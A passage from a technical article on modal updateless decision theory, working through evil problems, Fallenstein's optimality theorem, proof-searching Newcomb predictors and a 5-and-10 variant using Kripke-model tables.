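| 3 | 2 | false | true | 2 | best |
| 4 | 2 | false | true | 2 | best |

The agent in PA+1 ignores world 0. At world 1, action 1 gets the best outcome, so the implication A₁ → U₁ holds there. At world 2, the agent takes action 1 again but does not get U₁, so the implication fails. From world 3 on, the agent takes action 2, which gets the best outcome, and its choice no longer changes.

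This result depends on the order in which the agent lists its actions. PA+1 can't prove the relevant entry of the table, "action 2 leads to the best outcome", because that entry is false at world 1. It can prove A₂ → U₁ only because the agent doesn't take action 2 at world 1. If the agent in PA+1 lists action 2 first, it takes actions 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 at worlds 0 to 4 and then stays with action 1, so it gets only the second-best outcome. Modal UDT in PA+2 takes action 2 whichever order it uses.

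Modal UDT in PA+1 also has an evil problem. In the universe (⊥, ⊤), it takes action 1 at worlds 0 and 1, action 2 at world 2, and action 1 from world 3 on. In the problem built from these actions, it gets its second-best outcome, while the agent that always takes action 2 again gets the best. Adding more axioms moves the world where modal UDT takes action 2 to a higher number but doesn't eliminate it.

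### Does the rival win only by computing longer?

A commenter on Fallenstein's construction thought the comparison was misleading. To do better than UDT here, a rival has to work out what UDT does and then do something else, so it has to compute for strictly longer, and it is unsurprising that a longer computation can get a better result. The commenter suggested a weaker standard, that UDT should do at least as well as any given rival on a fair problem once it is told what the rival chooses. For example, if the rival takes action 2, UDT can then take action 2 as well.

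The same reader then found a counterexample to this defence. In it, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if UDT would one-box *after being told that the rival two-boxes*. UDT still treats its own choice as linked to the contents of the box, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while the rival two-boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Random choices don't solve the problem either. The reader observed that an agent can escape evil problems that reward any difference in action by randomizing in a universe that can't observe its coin flips, but drnickbone's second problem covers this case. The agent may take one of ten boxes, and the predictor has put a million dollars in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, with ties going to the lowest number. The least likely box has a probability of at most 10%, so TDT wins at most 10% of the time. TDT does best by picking each box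 with equal probability, which puts the money in box 1, so a rival who sees this takes box 1 and always wins. Adding more boxes can make TDT's chance of winning arbitrarily small.

The constant agent "action 2" doesn't compute for longer than modal UDT, since it computes nothing. But on every fair problem some constant agent gets the best possible outcome, because some action is best. A decision theory required to match all of them on every fair problem would have to guess right every time. Whoever recommends "action 2" for the evil problem first has to find out what modal UDT does, which takes stronger axioms in the modal setting. So I think the original objection is better stated in terms of what an agent can prove, which is also what the positive results depend on.

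### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every fair problem P there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get on P. The theorem adapts an earlier result for proofs of bounded length, which Fallenstein worked out with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares.

The idea is that a fair problem has a definite table of actions and outcomes, however hard it is to read, and that an agent with strong enough axioms can read it. The bluntest way to make the axioms strong enough is to add the table itself. Let φ be

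P_f(1)[1] ∧ P_f(2)[2] ∧ … ∧ P_f(m)[m],

which means that action 1 leads to level f(1), action 2 to level f(2), and so on. The conjunction has to run over the m actions. Fallenstein's formula has n, the number of levels, as its upper limit, which is a slip. Every conjunct is true by the definition of f, so φ is true.

Let j* be the best level in the table, and let i* be the first action on the agent's list that leads to it. We claim that modal UDT takes action i*. It searches through the pairs of level and action in order, so we must show that the search for level j* and action i* succeeds and that every earlier search fails.

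**The best action is provably good.** Reason in PA+φ, and suppose that the agent takes action i*.

1. The agent takes exactly one action, so its list of formulas matches the list with ⊤ in place i* and ⊥ everywhere else.
2. By fairness, which GL proves and PA can therefore use, the agent gets whatever outcome the table has in row i*.
3. By φ, that outcome is level j*.

So PA+φ proves A_i* → U_j*. The argument holds whether or not the agent takes action i*.

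**No earlier search succeeds.** Suppose one did, and let the first success be for level j and action i. The agent then takes action i, so Aᵢ is true. PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and everything PA+φ proves is true because φ is true. Hence Uⱼ is true, and the agent gets level j by taking action i, which means f(i) = j. But the pair (j, i) comes before (j*, i*) in the search. So either j is better than j*, which is impossible because j* is the best level in the table, or j equals j* and i comes before i*, which is impossible because i* is the first action that leads to j*.

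The search order again makes spurious proofs harmless, because they can exist only for pairs after (j*, i*), which the agent never reaches.

The truth of φ matters as much as its strength. Suppose an agent in the evil problem for PA used the false axiom ¬B₁ (modal UDT in PA doesn't take action 1). The agent would prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome, take action 1, and get the second-best outcome.

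Suppose action 1 gets the best outcome if PA is consistent and action 2 gets it otherwise. Here f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2, and both conjuncts of φ reduce to ¬□⊥, so the special axiom for this problem is the one that turns PA into PA+1. Modal UDT in PA, with action 1 listed first, takes actions 1, 2, 1, 2 at worlds 0 to 3 and then stays with action 2, the wrong one. In PA+1 it takes action 1 at every world.

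### Matching any rival whose result is provable

The theorem may seem a little too easy, since the agent gets the answer as an axiom. A commenter named Paul suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein then proved. Let T be any modal decision theory and P any fair problem. If φ is true, and PA+φ proves which action T takes on P and which level it gets, then modal UDT in PA+φ gets a level on P at least as good as T's.

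Suppose T takes action i and gets level j. PA+φ proves this, and by fairness it also proves that row i of the table has level j. The first half of the earlier proof then shows that PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, where Aᵢ refers to modal UDT's action, not T's. So modal UDT stops at this pair or an earlier one. Wherever it stops, the implication it acts on is true, so it gets the level it was searching for, which is j or better.

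This version doesn't require knowing the whole table or which action is best. If PA+φ proves what results ten rivals get, modal UDT does at least as well as the best of them. The original theorem is the special case where the rival is the constant agent "action i*". The original φ was therefore stronger than necessary, since the conjunct for i* is enough for this agent.

The result also explains why the proposal to tell UDT its rival's choice fails. PA already proves that the agent "always take action 2" takes action 2, but UDT lacks a proof of the outcome that agent gets. On its own evil problem, modal UDT in PA+φ can't prove that a rival gets the best outcome, no matter which true φ it uses. If it could, it would get the best outcome itself, and it provably doesn't.

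### One family of axioms is enough

The formula φ depends on the problem, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a special axiom for each problem is unnecessary. Every true closed formula follows from ¬□^ℓ⊥ for large enough ℓ, so one can use PA+ℓ with a high enough ℓ instead. These axioms concern only the consistency of PA and its extensions, not boxes, predictors or payoffs. This mostly answers the worry that the theorem supplies the agent with the solution.

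The fact about closed formulas was already in Boolos's textbook when the simplification first came up, but it was thought to be an unpublished result from an alternate draft of the Prisoner's Dilemma paper by Barasz and colleagues.

The Kripke model also gives a usable value for ℓ. Suppose boxes in the formulas of P are nested at most d deep. Substituting ⊤ and ⊥ for the action letters adds no boxes, so each entry of the table has depth at most d, and its truth value is constant from world d on. PA+d therefore proves every true entry, and modal UDT gets the best possible outcome in PA+ℓ for every ℓ ≥ d. The classic puzzles have no boxes, so d = 0 and plain PA is enough. For the problem that depends on PA's consistency, d = 1.

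The bound guarantees success, but an agent can also succeed in a weaker theory. One can write the evil problem for PA with boxes nested two deep, because B₁ is equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. The bound therefore gives PA+2, but modal UDT in PA+1 also succeeds if it lists action 1 first.

Fallenstein checked that the theorem also holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule. This version requires a provable outcome for every action, so it needs the full conjunction over all m actions, which PA+d proves.

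### An ℓ for each problem, but no ℓ for all

The negative and positive results are compatible because the choice of ℓ can depend on the problem. For every fair problem, there is an ℓ such that modal UDT in PA+ℓ is optimal on that problem, but no single ℓ makes it optimal on all fair problems, because each PA+ℓ has an evil problem.

With two actions and action 1 listed first, modal UDT in PA+ℓ behaves in the universe (⊥, ⊤) just as it does for small ℓ. It takes action 2 at world ℓ+1 and action 1 at all the others. In the evil problem for PA+ℓ, action 2 therefore pays best everywhere except at world ℓ+1. Working through the model for the first few cases gives:

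| Agent | Evil problem for PA | Evil problem for PA+1 | Evil problem for PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT in PA | second-best | second-best | second-best |
| Modal UDT in PA+1 | best | second-best | second-best |
| Modal UDT in PA+2 | best | best | second-best |
| Always action 2 | best | best | best |

In general, each version of modal UDT solves exactly the evil problems of the weaker versions. If the agents listed action 2 first, the same construction would produce problems in which action 1 is the best choice, so the bottom row is not a reason to always take action 2.

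The theorem starts with a fixed problem and then chooses the axioms. If the problem instead refers to whatever agent is about to face it, strengthening the agent also changes the problem, so the stronger agent fails too. The theorem is therefore less useful than the word "optimal" suggests for somebody who wants to build one agent and then run it on unknown problems. It is more useful for somebody who knows how deeply the boxes in the problems can be nested, since a single ℓ then covers them all. How much failing its own evil problem should count against an agent is a separate question, because no action it could have returned would have earned *it* the best outcome.

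One could add the whole sequence ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥, … to PA at once. An agent with a provability oracle for this system can prove every true entry in the table of any fair problem written in GL, and the system proves nothing false, so both halves of the optimality proof apply and the agent is optimal on all such problems. No list of GL formulas can describe this agent, since otherwise it would have an evil problem written in GL and would fail it. Writing its evil problem requires a second box, for provability in the larger system, and the agent fails that problem in the same way as the other agents fail theirs.

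## Predictors that use proofs, and mismatches in proof strength

The optimality theorem for modal UDT applies only to fair problems, in which the outcome depends just on the agent's action. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor runs the agent, but not if it searches for a proof of what the agent will do. Against a predictor that searches for proofs, modal UDT never gets the million dollars, however many consistency axioms it has.

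### Newcomb's problem with a proof search

Suppose the predictor puts the million in the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. With a₁ for one-boxing and a₂ for two-boxing, the problem is

(a₂ ∧ □a₁, a₁ ∧ □a₁, a₂ ∧ ¬□a₁, a₁ ∧ ¬□a₁),

and the four levels pay $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0.

This isn't fair, for the same reason that (□a₁, ¬□a₁) isn't. The agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both one-box, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets $0.

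PA proves nothing false, so the predictor never fills the box for an agent that two-boxes, and no agent ever receives $1,001,000. The predictor may, however, leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes. The top level, a₂ ∧ □a₁, was provably equivalent to ⊥ when the predictor ran the agent, but it no longer is. To rule it out, PA would have to prove □a₁ → a₁, and by Löb's theorem it proves that only if it proves a₁.

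Fallenstein and Soares ran their evaluator on this problem and found that modal UDT does whatever its default action is, which means all its proof searches fail. Their hand proof gave the same answer once they had corrected it.

The table shows how this happens when the agent searches PA and lists one-boxing first. The second column gives the first implication that counts as provable at each world, which is the one the agent acts on.

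| World | First search to succeed | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and up | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

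At world 1 the agent two-boxes because it has "proved" that it won't, just as it does when the predictor runs it. In that version, two-boxing pays only $1,000 at world 1, which refutes the implication "if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000". Here the predictor at world 1 checks only world 0, where the agent one-boxed, so the box is full and two-boxing does pay $1,001,000. The implication still holds at world 1, so the agent two-boxes at world 2 as well. The box is empty from world 2 on, because world 1 is a counterexample to "the agent one-boxes".

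Below world 3, the agent one-boxes only at world 0, where it gets $1,000,000. At world 3 it concludes that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes and gets nothing. From world 4 on, one-boxing has paid both $1,000,000 and $0 at lower worlds, and two-boxing has paid both $1,001,000 and $1,000. None of the eight implications is then provable, so the agent falls back on its default.

An agent whose default is one-boxing earns $0, and one whose default is two-boxing earns $1,000.

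### Search order and proof strength

The result that Fallenstein and Soares reported depends on the order of the actions. If the agent still searches PA but lists two-boxing first, it never reaches its default:

| World | First search to succeed | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
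| 2 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 3 and up | one-boxing yields $0 | one-box | empty | $0 |

The agent one-boxes because it has proved that one-boxing earns it nothing. It would rather two-box for $1,000, but it can't prove that two-boxing pays this. To do so, it would have to prove "if I two-box, the predictor has no proof that I one-box". That is □A₁ → A₁ again, which PA doesn't prove.

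PA+1 does prove it, since the only counterexample is at world 0, which PA+1 ignores. An agent that searches PA+1 with two-boxing listed first takes actions 2, 2, 1 at worlds 0 to 2, and from world 3 on it two-boxes for $1,000, knowing that the box is empty. With one-boxing listed first, PA+1 makes no difference, because the agent goes through the same steps as in PA one world later. The four cases are:

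| Proof system | Listed first | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | one-boxing | default | $0 or $1,000 |
| PA+1 | one-boxing | default | $0 or $1,000 |
| PA | two-boxing | one-box | $0 |
| PA+1 | two-boxing | two-box | $1,000 |

The box is empty in all of them, while the agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000.

An agent that searches for proofs in PA+ℓ and lists one-boxing first takes its default action for every ℓ. If it lists two-boxing first, it gets $1,000 for every ℓ ≥ 1. If the predictor searches PA+M instead of PA, the agent that lists one-boxing first still takes its default action. The agent that lists two-boxing first gets $1,000 if its system is strictly stronger than the predictor's (ℓ > M) and $0 otherwise. Extra strength can help the agent here only by letting it prove that the box is empty.

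When the predictor uses proofs, the order of the list and the strength of the axioms determine what the agent actually does, although neither concerns the boxes or the money. When the predictor runs the agent instead, they affect only how many worlds pass before the agent settles on one-boxing.

### Why modal UDT can't provably one-box

The PA predictor leaves the box empty for every version of modal UDT. Suppose PA proved that the agent one-boxes, and so that it doesn't two-box. Modal UDT gets its top outcome whenever PA proves that it doesn't take one of its actions, so it would get $1,001,000. But only an agent that two-boxes can get that much, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore doesn't prove that modal UDT one-boxes, which the predictor requires to fill the box.

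The implicit chicken rule causes this. The rule protects the agent on fair problems, but an agent that does something else whenever PA proves what it will do can't be predicted by proof, and this predictor pays only agents it can predict.

Wanting the last $1,000 causes part of the trouble. Suppose an agent regards $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 as equally good, so that its top level is □a₁, a full box. If it lists one-boxing first, it first searches for a proof that one-boxing leads to a full box. The search succeeds at world 0, where everything is provable. The agent one-boxes there and finds the box full, so the search also succeeds at world 1, and so on at every world. PA proves that this agent one-boxes, and it gets the million. An agent that wants the extra $1,000 first looks for a way to get it, and so loses the million. The order of the list still matters. If two-boxing comes first, the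 indifferent agent two-boxes at world 0, which is enough to keep the box empty, and it ends up with $0.

### A stronger agent and a stronger predictor

Modal UDT uses the same proof system for all its searches. The later searches often need to use the fact that the earlier ones failed, but PA can't prove that any search in PA fails, and the same is true of PA+1. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version that avoids this problem. Its first search uses PA+1, its second PA+2, and so on, so each search can rely on the consistency of all the systems used before it.

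Escalation helps a little against the predictor that searches PA, because the agent's behaviour no longer depends on the order in which it lists its actions. Working through the model shows that the escalating agent two-boxes in either order without needing its default. It gets only $1,000 because the opaque box is still empty.

One could also strengthen the predictor. PA can't predict modal UDT well because the agent's action depends on which searches fail, and stronger systems can prove more such failures. LaVictoire conjectured that a strong enough predictor would behave as the informal story requires. Let m be larger than the number of searches the escalating agent makes, and let the payoff be a simple function of two things: the agent's action, and which actions PA+m proves that the agent takes. He conjectured that:

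- PA+m proves that the agent takes whatever action it does take.
- The agent takes the action that is best on the assumption that the prediction is correct.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts with m = 100, using a separate universe for each. The agent has two actions, α and β, and lists α first.

In the first universe, β yields 5. Action α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 0 otherwise. The agent first looks for a proof that α yields 10. If it found one, it would take α and, since the statement it proved is true, receive 10. PA+100 would then have to prove the false statement that the agent takes β, so this search fails. The first search to succeed is the one for a proof that β yields 5, which is easy to find, so the agent takes β.

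PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent takes β. There is a model in which the axioms of PA+100 hold but PA+100 is inconsistent. In that model, PA proves the inconsistency, and therefore proves that PA+100 proves every statement, including "the agent takes β". PA then also proves that α yields 10, so the first search succeeds and the agent takes α. Since PA+100's theorems hold in every model of its axioms, "the agent takes β" is not one of them.

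On the linear Kripke model, the situation in this argument is world 100:

| World | Action | PA+100 proves β | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | α | true | 10 |
| 101 | α | false | 0 |
| 102 and up | β | false | 5 |

The table also shows that PA+102 proves that the agent takes β. But a predictor inside the universe can't use this, because if the universe mentions PA+102 instead of PA+100, the agent's last α moves up from world 101 to world 103, and PA+102 can't predict the agent's action either. The evil problems behave the same way when one strengthens the agent.

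In the second universe, β again yields 5, but the payoffs of α are reversed, so α yields 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 10 otherwise. An agent that always takes α gets 10. The escalating agent first looks in PA+1 for a proof that α yields 10. Such a proof would have to show that if the agent takes α, PA+100 has no proof that it takes β. PA+1 can't prove this because it can't prove that PA+100 is consistent. The search fails, and the agent eventually proves that β yields 5 and takes it. On the model, the agent takes α at worlds 0, 1 and 3, and β at world 2 and every world from 4 on.

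This time PA+100 predicts the agent correctly. If the prediction is correct, α is worth 10 and β is worth 5, and the agent takes β. The second part of the conjecture therefore fails in a universe where the first part holds.

Newcomb's problem itself gives another counterexample to the first part. If the predictor searches PA+100, the escalating agent one-boxes, in either order, but PA+100 can't prove that it does, so the agent gets $0, which is worse than its result against the weaker predictor. The agent makes only eight searches, none of them in a system stronger than PA+8. None of these systems can prove that PA+100 has no proof of one-boxing, so the agent can't find out that two-boxing would pay $1,000.

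### Trusting a predictor and simulating it

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests a different kind of predictor, one that uses PA+Π₁. This theory is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. A Π₁ statement is a claim that every natural number has some property that a computer can check for any given number. One example is "PA is consistent", which means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

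"There is no proof of φ in PA" is also a Π₁ statement, so for each of modal UDT's proof searches that fails, PA+Π₁ has an axiom that no such proof exists. If a search succeeds, PA+Π₁ can prove that by exhibiting the proof. It can therefore always prove what modal UDT does. However, a halting oracle is no longer enough to determine what the predictor's system proves. That takes a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

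A correct prediction doesn't help modal UDT unless the agent can also prove that the prediction is correct. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives a case where it can. The predictor uses PA+Π₁, and the agent is modal UDT searching for proofs in ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory. Let φ be any statement built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not". The statements "the agent one-boxes" and "the agent two-boxes" are both of this form. ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves it:

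- ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ has a model, so whatever PA+Π₁ proves is true.
- Suppose φ is true. Write it as a list of alternatives, each of which joins Π₁ statements and negations of Π₁ statements with "and". One alternative is true. Its Π₁ statements are axioms of PA+Π₁. Each of its negations claims that some number fails a check, and PA+Π₁ can prove this by naming the number. ZFC can carry out this reasoning too.

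ZFC therefore proves that the box is full if and only if the agent one-boxes. For this agent, the problem is provably equivalent to (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥), the list for a predictor that runs the agent. The searches for $1,001,000 fail because a success would mean that the agent takes an action ZFC has ruled out. The agent then proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

If the two systems are swapped, the agent searches PA+Π₁ with a second-level oracle and the predictor searches ZFC with an ordinary halting oracle. A halting oracle can determine whether ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes, so PA+Π₁ proves the answer either way. This in effect lets the agent find out whether the box is full. If the box were full, the agent would prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and would two-box. If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and two-boxes.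 ZFC can formalize both cases of this argument, so it proves that the agent two-boxes. The box is therefore empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

This second case is known as "agent simulates predictor". LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher's description of it and introduces it as a problem in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. In LaVictoire's version, the agent searches all ZFC proofs up to a large length N, while the predictor searches all proofs in PA. The agent now stops after a limited time, so PA can prove what it does by a step-by-step calculation of its run. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so there is a short ZFC proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent one-boxes and finds the box full. When LaVictoire swaps the two systems, the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty.

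In both pairs of cases, one party has stronger axioms and the other has more deductive power, meaning more ability to find out what follows from its axioms. The agent does well when it has the stronger axioms, because it can then prove that the prediction will match its choice but can't work out the prediction first. When it has more deductive power, it treats the prediction as settled and chooses the best action given that prediction. This is odd for an updateless agent, because its choice then depends on the contents of the box, which it has learned by calculation instead of by looking.

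According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one could argue that the agent is right to two-box in the failing cases, because its system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent and so it has no reason to trust the prediction. The comment still calls it worrying that the agent's system proves "if I one-box, I get $0" without also proving "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". If the first were spurious, one would expect both.

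The defence doesn't extend to modal UDT in PA+1 against a predictor in PA. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and, if the agent lists two-boxing first, that the predictor never wrongly forecasts one-boxing. The agent still gets only $1,000. PA+1 can't prove that the box would be full if the agent one-boxed, and the predictor's proof search gives the agent no reason to expect this, since the search can miss true statements about the agent.

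### Two universes that no modal decision theory can both win

The failures so far belong to modal UDT and its variants, so a different decision theory might avoid them. LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff showed that no modal decision theory can do so across the board. They used two universes, each with a good outcome and a bad one, for an agent that either takes an action a or doesn't:

- Universe 1 is (□a, ¬□a). The outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes a.
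- Universe 2 is (□¬a, ¬□¬a). The outcome is good if PA proves that the agent doesn't take a.

Always taking a gets the good outcome in the first universe, and never taking a gets it in the second, but no modal decision theory T gets it in both.

Let X be the closed formula for "T takes a in universe 1", and let Y be the formula for "T takes a in universe 2".

1. Every universe letter in T is inside a box. If PA is inconsistent, every boxed formula is true, whichever universe T is in, so T does the same thing in both. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves □⊥ → (X ↔ Y).
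2. Suppose T wins in both universes. Then PA proves X, and PA proves ¬Y.
3. Together these contradict X ↔ Y, so by step 1 PA proves ¬□⊥.
4. That makes PA prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The argument is shorter on the Kripke model. Every box is true at world 0, so an agent there has no information about which universe it is in and must take the same action in both universes. Everything PA proves also holds at world 0, so if T takes a at world 0, PA can't prove that it doesn't take a in universe 2. If T doesn't take a at world 0, it loses in universe 1.

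Modal UDT in PA, with action *a* listed first, wins universe 1 but loses universe 2. In universe 1 it takes *a* at every world and gets the good outcome. In universe 2 it takes *a* at worlds 0 and 1 and refrains from world 2 on. So in reality it refrains, which is the action universe 2 rewards, but it still gets the bad outcome because it takes *a* at world 0. Adding axioms doesn't help, because modal UDT takes its first listed action at world 0 whatever its proof system. If it lists "don't take *a*" first, it wins universe 2 and loses universe 1.

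This negative result is stronger than the one for fair problems. An evil problem refers to the theory it defeats, and a version of modal UDT with stronger axioms solves it. Here, one fixed pair of extremely simple universes defeats every modal decision theory, and the proof doesn't depend on which system the theory uses. LaVictoire wasn't happy with the name "modal UDT" for this reason, since an agent that fulfills the philosophical idea of UDT should succeed on such problems. The theorem also makes it hard to blame modal UDT in particular, because any other modal decision theory would fail in at least one of the two universes.

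A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that a predictor that disregards world 0 would be easier to satisfy. Suppose there are N actions, and for each one a problem that rewards the agent if and only if PA+M proves that the agent takes that action. The commenter thinks that some decision theory wins all N problems if and only if M ≥ N − 1. With two actions, a predictor in PA+1 would then be enough to remove the impossibility. The suggested agent does one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails.

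Under Fallenstein's definition of a modal decision theory, this doesn't work, even if both universes use □_M in place of □. At worlds 0 to M, □_M φ is true for every φ, because there are no worlds from M upward to check. Both universes therefore give the good outcome at these worlds. T's action at world M depends only on the outcomes at worlds 0 to M−1, so T takes the same action at world M in both universes. Whatever PA+M proves holds at world M, so T loses in at least one universe. The argument applies to every M and any number of actions. A stronger predictor ignores more of the low worlds, but the agent also can't tell the two universes apart until a higher world.

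The suggestion does work if the agent has some other clue. Let universe 1 pay $10 or nothing and universe 2 pay $5 or nothing, with a predictor in PA+1 in both. The three levels are $10, $5 and $0, so universe 1 is (□₁a, ⊥, ¬□₁a) and universe 2 is (⊥, □₁¬a, ¬□₁¬a). Suppose the agent follows the theory "take a if and only if PA proves that I get $10". In universe 1, the agent takes a at every world and gets $10. In universe 2, nobody gets $10, so the agent takes a only at world 0, where everything is provable. The predictor ignores world 0 and proves that the agent doesn't take a, so the agent gets $5, the most that universe 2 pays. If the predictor used PA instead, taking a at world 0 would prevent that proof, and the agent would get nothing in universe 2.

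## How counterfactuals by proof go wrong

Modal UDT often fails against a predictor that uses proofs, because it can't prove what its actions lead to. It can also fail when PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. Fallenstein found a small decision problem in which one of these proofs is valid but seems to be wrong about what would happen if the agent took that action.

### What "if I did X" means to modal UDT

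Modal UDT evaluates an action by searching for proofs of Aᵢ → Uⱼ. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence if and only if the sentence is true in every *model* of PA. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with a zero, a successor operation, addition and multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms are true. So PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ if and only if outcome j occurs in every model of PA in which the agent takes action i.

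The ordinary natural numbers are one of these models, and what is true there is what really happens. The agent takes only one action there. Any model in which it takes a different action is *non-standard*, meaning it has extra elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, "some number codes a proof of φ" can be true because one of the extra elements fits the description. But these elements don't encode real proofs, as Arbital's *Standard provability predicate* explains, so a false sentence can count as "provable" in the model. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, there are even models in which □⊥ is true and every sentence counts as provable.

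Berarducci and Mamino (2021), in *Provability Logic: Models within Models in Peano Arithmetic*, read □φ as "φ is true in every model of PA of a certain limited complexity". PA can express this reading and prove it equivalent to the usual one. The formula ¬□⊥ then means that PA has such a model, and they show that PA can neither prove nor refute this.

Each row of a Kripke table corresponds to a kind of model. If □^(k+1)⊥ is true in a model and □^k⊥ is false, then every closed formula has the same truth value in that model as at world k. In models where all the formulas □^k⊥ are false, closed formulas have their real truth values. One can therefore see how modal UDT in PA evaluates an action by looking at the rows in which it takes that action.

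### A 5-and-10 problem with a provability condition

In Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. With the levels $10, $5 and $0, the problem is

P(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁, a₂, a₁ ∧ □¬a₁).

(Fallenstein's text repeats the first formula in third place, which is a misprint.)

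Action 1 looks like the right choice. PA proves only true statements, so if an agent takes action 1, PA does not prove that the agent doesn't take it, and the agent gets $10. For the agent (⊤, ⊥), which always takes action 1, the first formula reduces to ¬□⊥, which is true.

Modal UDT in PA takes action 2 instead. The reason is that PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, or "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't". Call this sentence C. The proof uses Löb's theorem:

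1. Suppose PA proves C. An agent that takes action 1 while □¬A₁ is true gets nothing, so PA also proves A₁ → U₃.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves A₂ → U₂, so the agent's search stops there at the latest and never reaches the default action. The agent must therefore have found a proof of A₁ → U₁ or of A₁ → U₂.
3. Either of these contradicts A₁ → U₃ unless A₁ is false, so PA proves ¬A₁.
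4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 yields nothing. The agent can't take action 1, because C would then imply that PA had proved something false.

The Kripke model confirms this. If the agent lists action 1 first, the table is:

| World | First search to succeed | Action | □¬A₁ | Payoff |
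|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 pays $10 | 1 | true | $0 |
| 1 | action 2 pays $10 | 2 | false | $5 |
| 2 and up | action 2 pays $5 | 2 | false | $5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where everything counts as provable, including the statement that it doesn't take action 1. It therefore rejects action 1 on the basis of models in which PA is inconsistent.

Listing action 2 first doesn't help. The agent then takes action 2 at world 0. At world 1, it has "proved" that it won't take action 1, so the implicit chicken rule makes it take action 1, but the same "proof" makes action 1 pay nothing. From world 2 on, the agent takes action 2. The chicken rule ensures that there are models in which the agent takes action 1, but the condition for the $10 fails in all of them.

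### Do stronger axioms help?

Fallenstein's text states in one place that modal UDT also fails with proof systems stronger than PA, and in another that the argument works only for PA. The calculation shows that the answer depends on the order of the actions. The table gives the action and payoff of modal UDT in PA+1, first in the original universe and then in one where the condition on action 1 refers to proofs in PA+1:

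| World | Original universe, action 1 listed first | Original universe, action 2 listed first | PA+1 universe, action 1 listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, $0 | 2, $5 | 1, $0 |
| 1 | 1, $10 | 2, $5 | 1, $0 |
| 2 | 1, $10 | 1, $0 | 2, $5 |
| 3 and up | 1, $10 | 2, $5 | 2, $5 |

Fallenstein's definition of modal UDT lists action 1 first. This agent takes action 1 at both world 0 and world 1, so at world 1 there is no longer a "proof" that it doesn't, and it gets $10. Proofs in PA+1 don't depend on world 0, so the agent can prove that action 1 pays $10, and it takes action 1 at every later world. If the universe also uses PA+1, its proofs don't depend on world 0 either, and the agent fails as before. In general, if the universe uses PA+M, an agent that lists action 1 first and searches PA+ℓ gets $10 when ℓ > M and $5 otherwise.

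An agent that lists action 2 first gets $5 for every ℓ and M. It takes action 2 at worlds 0 to ℓ, so when it tries action 1 at world ℓ+1, the universe has a "proof" that it won't take action 1. The claim that stronger systems fail is therefore correct for this order but wrong for the order in Fallenstein's own version of the agent.

This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because the problem isn't provably fair. Fallenstein suspected this but didn't check it. The agent (⊤, ⊥) and an agent whose formula for action 1 is ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, which is true only at world 1, both take action 1 at that world. The first gets $10 there and the second gets nothing, so the fairness formula is false at world 1 and GL can't prove it. In reality, though, every agent that takes action 1 gets $10 and every agent that takes action 2 gets $5, so the problem is fair in the informal sense.

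### Counterfactuals about another agent

An agent uses a first-person counterfactual when it asks "what if I did X?" while deciding, and somebody uses a third-person counterfactual when they ask whether another agent should have done X. Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* adapts modal UDT's proof search to answer third-person questions.

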